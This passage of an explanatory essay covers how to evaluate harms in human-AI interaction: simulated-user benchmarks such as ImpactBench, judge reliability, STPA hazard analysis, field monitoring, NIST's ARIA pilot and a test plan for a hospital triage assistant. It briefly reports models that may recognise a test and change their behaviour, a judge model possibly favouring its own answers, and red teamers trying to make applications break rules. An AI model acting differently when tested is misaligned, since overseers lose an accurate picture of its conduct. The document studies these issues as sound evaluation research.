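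Schemmer's participants received wrong advice half the time. Anyone who noticed would sensibly stop trusting the advice, so the same people might accept more errors from a system that is nearly always right. Starting with a run of correct suggestions, as in the mammography experiment, helps build trust. Researchers can also analyse the first seeded error separately, because nobody has seen the system fail before then. This uses only one error per person, so 100 participants give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. A more expensive option is to give different groups systems with different error rates, which would also test whether better models lead people to check less.

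Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried about models that change during a trial. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through, early and late participants will have used different systems. Using a frozen version throughout solves this, but a hospital may be using a different model by the time the results appear. The findings may still apply if they concern how people respond to a kind of error. Suppose pharmacists catch 40% of wrong but believable doses, and a new model makes such errors in 0.5% of cases instead of 1%. The hospital can expect uncaught errors to fall from 0.6% to 0.3% of cases, provided that pharmacists check as carefully as before and the new errors are no harder to spot. Repeating a small part of the study with the new model would test both assumptions at much less cost than a full trial.

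## Simulated users and conversation benchmarks

A developer who updates a chatbot every few weeks can't run a new trial with people for each update. It is cheaper to have one language model play the user and another score the transcripts. Unlike a static evaluation, this kind of conversation benchmark can detect behaviour that appears only after several turns.

Suppose a developer worries that its chatbot does students' thinking for them. It can turn this worry into a score in six steps:

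1. Name behaviours that an observer could find in a transcript, such as asking the student for her own idea (desirable) or writing the whole essay (harmful).
2. Write scenarios that give the chatbot a chance to show these behaviours, each with a persona, such as a tired 16-year-old whose essay is due tomorrow.
3. Instruct a model to play the student, with a goal and certain moves at set points, such as mentioning the deadline in her third message.
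4. Let the simulated student and the chatbot talk for several turns.
5. Give the transcript and a definition of the behaviour to a judge, a model that decides whether the behaviour occurred.
6. Have people check samples of the scenarios, conversations and verdicts.

The simulated student adapts her wording to the chatbot's replies but makes the same planned moves with every chatbot, so the scores are easier to compare.

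### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, each describe one behaviour. A model passes a positive metric (460 of the total) by showing a desirable behaviour and a negative metric (the other 349) by avoiding a harmful one.

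Each metric had three scenarios, each with one version for a teenager and one for an adult. Running these on ten models produced 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. The judge was given the transcript and the definition of the behaviour, but was not told whether the behaviour counted as desirable or harmful.

| Area | Showed desirable behaviour | Avoided harmful behaviour |
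|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The simulated users had hidden instructions to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the model resisted, so these figures don't mean that chatbots behave harmfully in nearly half of ordinary conversations. The gap between 68.7% and 53.1% also doesn't show that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful, because the two sets of metrics test different behaviours.

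Comparisons between models are more informative because all ten faced the same scenarios. The models' scores varied much more for avoiding harmful behaviour (from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra) than for showing desirable behaviour (59.2% to 75.1%).

Results for single behaviours are much less certain. When the user was a teenager, models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone. But each age group had only 30 conversations on that metric, so the difference is eight conversations.

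In one conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help with a job offer. The user's current job was stable but had no prospects. The new one promised a better career but meant moving, with higher housing costs and less contact with family and friends. The model first suggested a way to weigh these factors and asked about money, professional growth and whether the move would be reversible. The user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and the model told them to turn down the offer. When the user challenged this, the model admitted it had been too certain and returned to the trade-offs.

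Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count the instruction as a failure because the model made the decision for the user. A reviewer who read only the first or last reply would have missed it. But someone who has repeatedly asked for a straight answer may be better off getting one, and the transcript can't show whether this user was.

### Does the simulated user act like a person?

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested how well 45 language models predict the way groups of people answer multiple-choice questions. The questions came from 20 datasets on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic choices. In its simplest form, the score is

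100 × (1 − error of the model's prediction / error of an even split)

If 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives, a prediction of an even split between yes and no is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18, so it scores 100 × (1 − 18/30) = 40. The best model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split.

On SimBench, training models to follow instructions made their predictions of people's answers better on questions where most people agree and worse where people differ. This may help explain why the simulated patients in Bean's medical experiment were much more alike than real people. SimBench tests only single answers, so it doesn't measure how well a model plays a user in conversation.

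Newer studies do test conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing customers with 31 simulated customers on 165 customer-service tasks. The same AI agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the relevant information at once and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

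More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulation scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Telling a model how real customers behave made some of its behavior more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and found similar problems. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to play "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. A detailed persona can make a simulated user less realistic, probably because it gives the model more to talk about.

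Training a model on real users' messages may make it a more realistic simulated user. One such model, UserLM, was the closest match to real users on most of Liu's measures, though some of the test conversations came from a collection used to train it. It scored only 62.0 in Zhou's customer-service tasks, which required following detailed instructions.

A model that plays a layperson also has knowledge the layperson lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people and role-played characters revealed knowledge they shouldn't have had. This makes automation bias especially hard to simulate. A model told to play a hurried pharmacist may catch a wrong dose because its training covered the right one, or miss it because a mistake fits the role, so neither result shows how often real pharmacists check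 the dose.

Average scores can hide such errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average of 50%. With real American customers, the average was similar, at 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, and with 30.8% on tasks with a simulated rate of 0%. Part of the second gap is expected, because the researchers chose those tasks for the agent's failure in all five runs.

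The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers, compared with 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have missed this difference.

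The simulated customers in these studies were mostly too easy to deal with, but those in ImpactBench may be too difficult. The project's own experts judged that 71% of a sample of its users put significant or extreme pressure on the model. They also rated 81% as somewhat or very realistic, though realistic conversations can still be rare.

Testing with several simulators shows how much a result depends on the choice of simulator. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, changing the simulator changed how the conversations went but not whether human participation improved the results. But simulators can share errors, a problem *Wrong Together* (2026) examines, so agreement among them can't replace a comparison with people.

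### Does the judge score correctly?

To check ImpactBench's judge, 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Two raters who guess will also agree sometimes, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. ImpactBench's judge had a kappa of 0.667, or two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Given the observed agreement of 83.3%, this implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.667.

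That is fairly good, but it is little evidence about most of the benchmark, because only 36 conversations, covering four of the 809 metrics, had more than one outside reviewer. If the 83.3% comes from those 36, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 92%.

The experts also disagreed with one another. Choosing between pass, borderline and fail, pairs of experts gave the same verdict 73.3% of the time on whether a model corrected a false sense of intimacy, but only 44.4% of the time on whether it guided a learner step by step. The models scored worst in learning, so some of those failures may come from a disputed definition. All ten models failed every conversation on seven metrics about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the definitions and verdicts before blaming the models.

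GPT-5.6 Luna scored its own conversations as well as the other models', and it came second on both kinds of metric. That ranking may be accurate, but a model could give higher scores to answers that resemble its own. Rescoring a sample with models from other companies would help to rule this out.

Even an unbiased judge can greatly overstate how common a rare behaviour is. If a judge detects a share s of true cases and raises a false alarm in a share f of the others, then

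true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge is right five times out of six, whether or not the behaviour is present, and reports the behaviour in 20% of conversations. The true rate is (0.20 − 0.167)/(0.833 − 0.167), or 5%. If a new version of the chatbot doubles the true rate to 10%, the reported rate rises only from 20% to 23.3%. A developer can estimate the judge's two error rates by having people label a random sample of transcripts, but has to repeat this if the judge makes different mistakes with a new model.

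Replacing the judge with a fixed rule doesn't necessarily help. The customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used checks whether the database ends up in the right state. People playing the customers thought that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. The customers may sometimes have been wrong, because they couldn't see the database, but the rule clearly doesn't measure their experience.

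### Does the scored behaviour affect people?

Few conversation benchmarks test whether the behaviour they score affects users. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces an exception, AnthroBench, which measures how human-like chatbots seem. It scores 14 behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, claiming to have a body and expressing empathy.

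A simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. Three judges from different companies scored 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it. A word count measured the other behaviour, the use of words such as "I". For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first reply.

The researchers then randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had instructed one version to behave in human-like ways often and the other to do so rarely, and the benchmark's scores confirmed the difference. People rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. People who talked with the first version were also more likely to describe it as they would a person.

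This is much better evidence than a high score from a judge, because it links the measured behaviours to a change in real users. But the two versions differed in many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which ones caused the change, or whether the smaller differences between commercial chatbots affect users. Seeing a chatbot as human-like also isn't a harm in itself, so showing harm would require measuring its effects, such as misplaced trust or dependence.

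ImpactBench covers far more behaviours but has no such experiment. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric on supporting users' agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Some metrics could reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a benchmark that rewarded guiding questions and penalised direct help would have favoured the less effective tutor in the feedback trial that Fan cites. One of ImpactBench's expert reviewers similarly questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful.

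### What simulation can and can't do

Simulation makes it affordable to test many models on many behaviours. Paying people $20 an hour to hold ImpactBench's 48,540 conversations, at ten minutes each, would cost about $162,000, and each full retest would cost the same again. Simulation also allows tests of situations that would be unethical to create for volunteers, such as a teenager in crisis asking a chatbot to keep a secret from her parents.

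Running the same scenarios on every version of a model can reveal whether an update has made it worse. ImpactBench's overall scores are precise enough to suggest a difference of about two points between GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna in avoiding harmful behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). But it tests each model in only six conversations per metric, so a fall from five passes to four is weak evidence that the model has got worse. To reliably detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 70% on one behaviour, a developer would need about 290 independent conversations with each version.

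A good score may not carry over to the product people use. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule out that models recognised the test and changed their behaviour. They also tested models through programming interfaces, whereas finished products may add memory, safeguards or special modes for learners.

Simulation can't measure losses of skill, trust or wellbeing, because a simulated user has none of these to lose. It can say that it feels lonelier after a conversation, but this only predicts what a person might say. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with simulated users, cautions that its measures of task success and realism don't assess users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare. Longer conversations would help detect behaviour that emerges late, but even a thousand simulated turns wouldn't show how a year of use affects a person. Economides and colleagues therefore recommend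 tests with simulated users as a substitute when data on real users are unavailable, especially before release, but consider data on user outcomes essential for validating them.

### Calibrating simulations with human studies

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Researchers can then check whether the systems rank in the same order with people.

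The smaller set can also correct the simulated result. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of 2,000 tasks with simulated users. On a random 200 of those tasks, it succeeds in 74% with simulated users and 60% with people. Subtracting the 14-point gap from 75% gives an estimated 61% success rate with people on the full set.

This removes the average bias, but it makes the estimate more precise than the 200 human results alone only if tasks that go well in simulation also tend to go well with people. If the two sets of results vary equally, their correlation must exceed about 0.5. The relationship was weak in Bean's experiment, so adding thousands of simulated conversations would have told researchers little about real patients.

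Linking a benchmark score to harm requires an experiment that varies the behaviour the score measures. Researchers could randomly assign people who are in a conflict to chatbots that wrongly take the user's side in 20%, 40% or 60% of test conversations, then record how many apologise within a month. Suppose each increase of 20 points lowers the share who apologise by 4 points. If an update then raises the benchmark figure from 30% to 45%, the developer can expect about 3 fewer people to apologise per 100 such users, which may be a reason to hold back the update.

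If developers train their models on the benchmark, its scores may stop predicting whether users apologise. A chatbot might learn not to tell users that they are right, because the judge checks for that, but still leave out the other person's side of the story. Its score would improve without any more users apologising, so researchers would need to repeat the human experiment from time to time with newer models.

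## Hazard analysis, field trials and monitoring after release

A hospital can't test everything that might go wrong between its staff and an AI system, so it needs a way to decide what to test. Suppose a group of eight emergency departments wants to introduce an AI triage assistant. A nurse questions each arriving patient and records the findings. The assistant reads them and suggests one of five levels of urgency, with a short reason. The nurse then decides which level to assign. The assistant also alerts the nurse if a waiting patient seems to be getting worse.

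*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in a system before anyone gets hurt. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's view that safety depends on how a system's parts interact. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) describe its four steps in *From Silos to Systems*.

The analyst begins by naming the losses that the people involved want to avoid. At the hospital, these include a patient dying because treatment came too late, and nurses losing the ability to judge urgency themselves. She then names the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a critically ill patient in the waiting room with a low urgency level. She limits the analysis to what the hospital and the developer can influence, which includes what the nurse sees on her screen but not how ill people are when they arrive.

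Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to them. Managers set staffing levels and rules for the nurses, the nurses decide who gets treatment first, and the developer updates the assistant. The diagram can expose a gap before anyone uses the system. For example, if nobody tells triage nurses what their patients turned out to have, a nurse who accepts a wrong suggestion will never find out it was wrong.

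For each action in the diagram, the analyst then looks for ways in which it could become unsafe.

| Problem with the action | Example at triage |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to take it | The nurse doesn't recheck a waiting patient because the assistant has given no alert |
| Someone takes it when it is dangerous | The nurse gives a critical patient a low level because the assistant suggested it |
| The timing is wrong | The nurse accepts a suggestion before she has entered the patient's blood pressure |
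| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse stops asking questions when the suggestion appears, before the patient mentions chest pain |

Finally, the analyst looks for causes. The nurse who accepts a suggestion too early may believe that the assistant already has the blood pressure from the monitor. The developer could correct that belief by displaying the measurements the assistant used, or withhold the suggestion until the assistant has the blood pressure. Each cause therefore leads to a safety requirement that the hospital can test.

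### What STPA has found, and where it struggles

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. In the sepsis case, they found that a doctor who overtrusts or misreads an alert might misdiagnose a baby. An audit of the model alone could miss this hazard because the model's accuracy might be acceptable. They also found that the system's role depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors must act on every alert, an officially advisory system in practice controls what they do.

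*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and a second method to study a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays, which staff can't do because of the radiation. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from faulty components. In response, the researchers wrote requirements that make safety depend less on people's timing and interpretation.

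These are predicted hazards, so neither project shows that STPA prevented an accident. Some evidence suggests that it finds more than older methods do. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared three methods on safety-critical software. People who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who listed how each component could fail, and 21% higher than those who worked backwards from an accident through a diagram of possible failures. They also took longer, by an average of 22 and 28 minutes respectively.

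The results depend heavily on the analyst. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which covers image generators, warns that a poor map of the system leads to an incomplete analysis, and that a company in a hurry to launch may spend less time on it. The results are also hard to validate because the failures haven't happened yet. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists. They add that a diagram of control and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. Such a diagram may therefore suit the triage assistant better than a companion chatbot, whose influence on a lonely user is hard to describe as control.

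Even a complete list of hazards doesn't show how likely each one is. As a partial remedy, *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes multiplying the usual risk estimate by a number between 0 and 2 that reflects how well the AI system, its operators and the organisation fit together. The paper illustrates this with a hydrogen-fuelling system but doesn't measure the number there. The upper limit of 2 also looks too low, because in the worked example of hurried users and fluent errors, the true harm rate was six times what separate tests predicted.

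STPA also takes a lot of work. For the insulin pump alone, the lead researcher met specialists every month for eight months. Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) expected it to need more training and more coordination between teams than the component-by-component method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA to cover AI development in more detail, and reports that the extended version found hazards that ordinary STPA missed but took longer.

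Language models could reduce the work by drafting the analysis, but they bring hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps people carry out STPA. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. An analyst who relies on such a tool can also make an omission error by missing a hazard that the tool left out.

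### Six ways to watch real use

The hospital can use STPA to identify which harms to look for, then use field methods to check whether they occur at work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Rao and colleagues found agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but few validated methods for doing it. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, and the report lists feedback loops between people and AI among the things that are hard to capture.

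No single field method detects every kind of interaction harm.

| Method | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model's errors on local cases | Any effect on staff, who never see the output |
| Staged introduction | Changes in outcomes, including those due to automation bias or poor communication | Harm that takes longer than the rollout |
| Randomised holdout | Feedback loops through data | Skill loss, if the same staff handle both groups |
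| Log analysis | Less checking, very heavy use | Whether a quick approval was correct |
| Periodic work without the tool | Skill loss | Errors that people make with the tool |
| Incident reports | Rare, severe and visible events | Errors that nobody notices |

In *silent running*, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but staff work as usual and don't see its output. Suppose nurses rate 5% of critical patients too low and the assistant rates 4% too low, including 1% that both rate too low. If nurses with the assistant always picked the better of the two ratings, they would underrate only 1%. If they always picked the worse one, they would underrate 5 + 4 − 1 = 8%. Only a test with nurses who see the suggestions can show where in that range they will fall. This range holds only if nurses keep asking the same questions once they have the assistant.

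In a *staged introduction*, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial, every department eventually gets the system, but in random order. Suppose serious delays fall from 5% to 4% of critical patients in the spring because fewer people come in. A department that switched to the assistant in March might credit it with the improvement. Comparing it with departments still waiting for the assistant would reveal the mistake, because their delays would have fallen too. The random order also stops managers from starting with the best-staffed department. Once the last department has switched, there is no comparison group left, so a one-year rollout will not detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

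After that, a *randomised holdout* keeps a random share of cases away from the system. The developer can use these cases to test new versions on data that earlier outputs haven't influenced. But the holdout can give a misleading picture of the system's benefit. Suppose nurses rate 95% of patients correctly with the assistant and 90% without it at first. If they lose skill and fall to 85% on the holdout patients, the assistant's apparent benefit doubles from 5 to 10 percentage points, although patients rated with the assistant are no better off. The hospital should therefore track the unaided results over time as well as the difference between the groups.

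Logs can show that nurses now accept suggestions after five seconds instead of 40, or that a chatbot user returns 30 times a night. To protect privacy, a hospital can record times and clicks without any text. If the text is needed, software can label each conversation and then delete it, so that analysts see only totals for groups of, say, at least 50 people. These totals can hide the people most at risk, because signs of overreliance may be concentrated among a few users, as Nguyen and colleagues found with companion apps. With these users' consent, an independent reviewer could examine some of their conversations.

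Having nurses periodically work without the assistant preserves their skill and also measures it, as a withdrawal test does. A second nurse needs to be on hand during this work, able to see the assistant's output and step in if the first nurse misses a critical patient.

Of these methods, only incident reports can reveal a harm nobody thought to look for. They are a poor measure of how often harm occurs, because staff have to notice an event and then decide to report it. If staff notice half of all harmful events and report a fifth of those, three reports correspond to about 30 events. A useful report records which version of the system was running, what it displayed and how busy the department was.

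### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried to combine laboratory and field evidence in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It has three levels of testing. *Model testing* uses prepared prompts to check whether an application has its claimed abilities. In *red teaming*, people try to make the application break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it for an ordinary purpose and then fill in a questionnaire.

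*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. According to NIST (2025), discussing a television series without revealing the plot stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around someone's diet represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias, and planning a trip represented the risk of confident false statements.

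In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report results from tests of three applications by 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They converted testers' questionnaire answers and experts' assessments of the conversations into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
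|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no margins of error. A more interesting result is that the meal planner did worst in model testing, though on a small sample, and much better with field testers. The researchers suggest that users may have missed problems that experts saw, that the application may handle isolated prompts badly, or that the prepared prompts didn't resemble real use.

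The field conversations give some evidence that users missed problems. Experts scored the meal planner's conversations at 3.56 for risk, while the users' answers came to 2.03. But users judged the television guide more harshly than the experts did, at 5.00 against 3.58. The two groups also answered different questions, so neither gap shows who was right.

Across the pilot, experts found rule violations in 49 of 267 calibrated judgements, or 18%. Withholding permitted information counted as a violation, and red teamers were trying to cause violations, so this isn't the rate that ordinary users would experience. In 111 of 964 earlier judgements, the experts couldn't tell whether the application had violated a rule, although the rules were simple and covered spoilers, diets and travel facts.

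The pilot shows that testers can collect all three kinds of evidence on the same application, but it provides much less evidence about interaction harms. NIST describes field testing as happening in "pseudo-real world conditions", and participants reported in a questionnaire whether they trusted the application and would cook the recommended meal. Nobody checked whether their trust was justified, and nobody followed them for months, so the pilot couldn't detect skill loss, dependence or feedback loops.

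ARIA's future is unclear. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists it among the agency's current research, but NIST's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, has material only from the pilot. In July, NIST (2026) described a newer programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Using unseen data helps prevent inflated scores, but the programme tests the models alone.

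### A test plan for the triage assistant

Suppose the eight departments together receive 200,000 patients a year, of whom 4,000 are critical. At present, 5% of the critical patients, or 200 a year, suffer a serious delay because a nurse rated their urgency too low. The STPA has identified five hazards, and the hospital plans a test for each.

| Hazard | Test | Threshold for passing | Who runs it |
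|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept a level that is too low | Nurses rate old cases with or without the assistant, which makes some seeded errors | With the assistant, they catch at most 5 points fewer critical patients | University team |
| Nurses stop asking questions too soon | Actors play patients who reveal a key fact only when asked | With the assistant, nurses learn the fact at most 5 points less often | University team |
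| The assistant misses a waiting patient who gets worse | Three months of silent running | It alerts for at least 90% of such patients, with at most three false alerts per shift | Hospital safety team |
| Nurses lose skill | Unaided tests on old cases every six months | Scores fall at most 3 points compared with departments still waiting for the assistant | University team |
| New versions learn nurses' mistakes | A second nurse rates a random 5% of patients without seeing the first rating or the assistant's output | Each new version misses no more critical patients than the old one | Hospital safety team |

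The hospital's safety board, which includes nurses and patients, sets and publishes these thresholds before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the assistant will be tempted to decide that a loss of 7 points is acceptable. The developer can help design the tests but doesn't score them. The board has the authority to stop the rollout.

When comparing results with and without the assistant, the hospital applies each threshold to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. Suppose each group judges only 40 critical cases, and nurses catch 90% without the assistant and 85% with it. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 19 percentage points to a gain of 9. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't count as a pass, because the study is too small to show that the assistant is safe. The hospital has to recruit more nurses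 or keep the assistant switched off.

If the assistant passes the first three tests, two randomly chosen departments start using it, and two more follow every three months. Reviewers examine the record of every critical patient without knowing which departments use the assistant. In the first three months, the first two departments should have about 250 critical patients and, at the old rate, 12 or 13 serious delays. The board pauses the rollout if there are 20 or more serious delays.

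If the assistant doesn't change the rate of serious delays, this rule has about a 3% chance of pausing the rollout by mistake. If the assistant doubles the rate, the rule has an 88% chance of catching the increase in those three months. If the rate rises by half, the chance is only about 42%, so the reviewers also compare all the departments again before each new pair starts. The rollout also pauses if the reviewers trace even one death to a wrong suggestion, and it stays paused until the board understands how the death happened.

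The last two tests continue after the rollout. If unaided scores fall too far, the hospital schedules more shifts without the assistant, and turns the assistant off if that doesn't help. The comparison with waiting departments ends when the last two departments start using the assistant. After that, the hospital can compare nurses' scores only with their own earlier scores or with those of another hospital. If a new version fails on the patients whom a second nurse rated, the hospital keeps the old version.

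### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the test with actors includes 300 sessions in which the patient is critical, and no nurse gives a dangerously low level. This is encouraging, but the true rate may not be zero. If the chance of a harmful event is p in every session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A rate of 1% would therefore produce no harmful events about one time in 20, the usual limit for ruling out a rate at 95% confidence. More generally, the highest rate compatible with no harmful events in n sessions is about 3/n (the *rule of three*). At this hospital, 1% of critical patients would be 40 people a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 sessions without a harmful event.

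The rule assumes that the sessions are independent. If ten nurses do 30 sessions each and the correlation between one nurse's sessions is 0.1, the 300 sessions give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 4%. The rule also assumes that the researchers would recognise every harmful event. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles. No affordable trial before release can therefore rule out very rare harms, and the hospital has to keep looking for them once patients depend on the system.

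### Obstacles and possible answers

Monitoring is fairly inexpensive. Having a second nurse rate 5% of patients adds 10,000 ratings a year. At five minutes each and $60 an hour, these cost $50,000, or 25 cents for every patient who arrives. The studies with actors and old cases cost a single hospital more, but several hospitals that buy the same assistant could share them. Each hospital would still need its own silent running, because its patients and record-keeping may differ.

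Consent is harder to obtain, because a patient with a stroke can't read a form before triage, and in a staged introduction whole departments switch at once. An ethics board may allow such a trial without individual consent if the risk is low and the hospital informs the public. There is a good argument for allowing it, since otherwise hospitals would often introduce the assistant everywhere at once and learn less about its effects. The second ratings don't deprive anyone of the assistant, because the first nurse still uses it. Nurses are research subjects too, so the hospital should tell them what it records.

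The developer usually holds the logs of what the assistant suggested, while the hospital knows what happened to the patients. Neither can find harmful suggestions without the other's data, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of data and incident information as one of the main barriers to monitoring. The hospital has most bargaining power before it buys, so the contract should give it a record of every suggestion with the time and the model version. Independent researchers could link this record to patients' outcomes on a secure computer and release only the totals. Users of consumer chatbots often have no hospital to bargain for them, so outsiders have to rely on conversations donated by volunteers or on what companies choose to publish.

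Freezing one version of the assistant is harder in a rollout than in a short study, because the hospital may need a security fix or want a better model. It can then run the new version silently beside the old one. If the two suggest different levels for 300 of 10,000 patients, senior nurses need to review only those 300 cases to see whether the new suggestions are better. If the new version also words its reasons differently, the hospital should repeat the test with seeded errors.

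People may also agree on the numbers and still disagree about what to do. Suppose the assistant prevents 40 serious delays a year among most patients but causes 10 among patients who speak little English, so the total falls from 200 to 170. Someone who wants to minimise overall harm will keep the assistant, while someone who objects to making a disadvantaged group worse off will turn it off. No trial can settle this disagreement, but the board can decide in advance how much extra harm to any one group it will accept. It can also look for a way to avoid the choice, such as having nurses triage patients who speak little English without the assistant, which may keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

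Strict thresholds can also lead to deaths by prolonging testing. If the assistant would prevent a net 30 serious delays a year, every three months of further testing allows seven or eight that it would have prevented. That is a reason to run tests in parallel and to require no more certainty than the decision needs. It is a weak reason to skip tests, because without them the hospital doesn't know whether the assistant prevents 30 delays a year or causes them.
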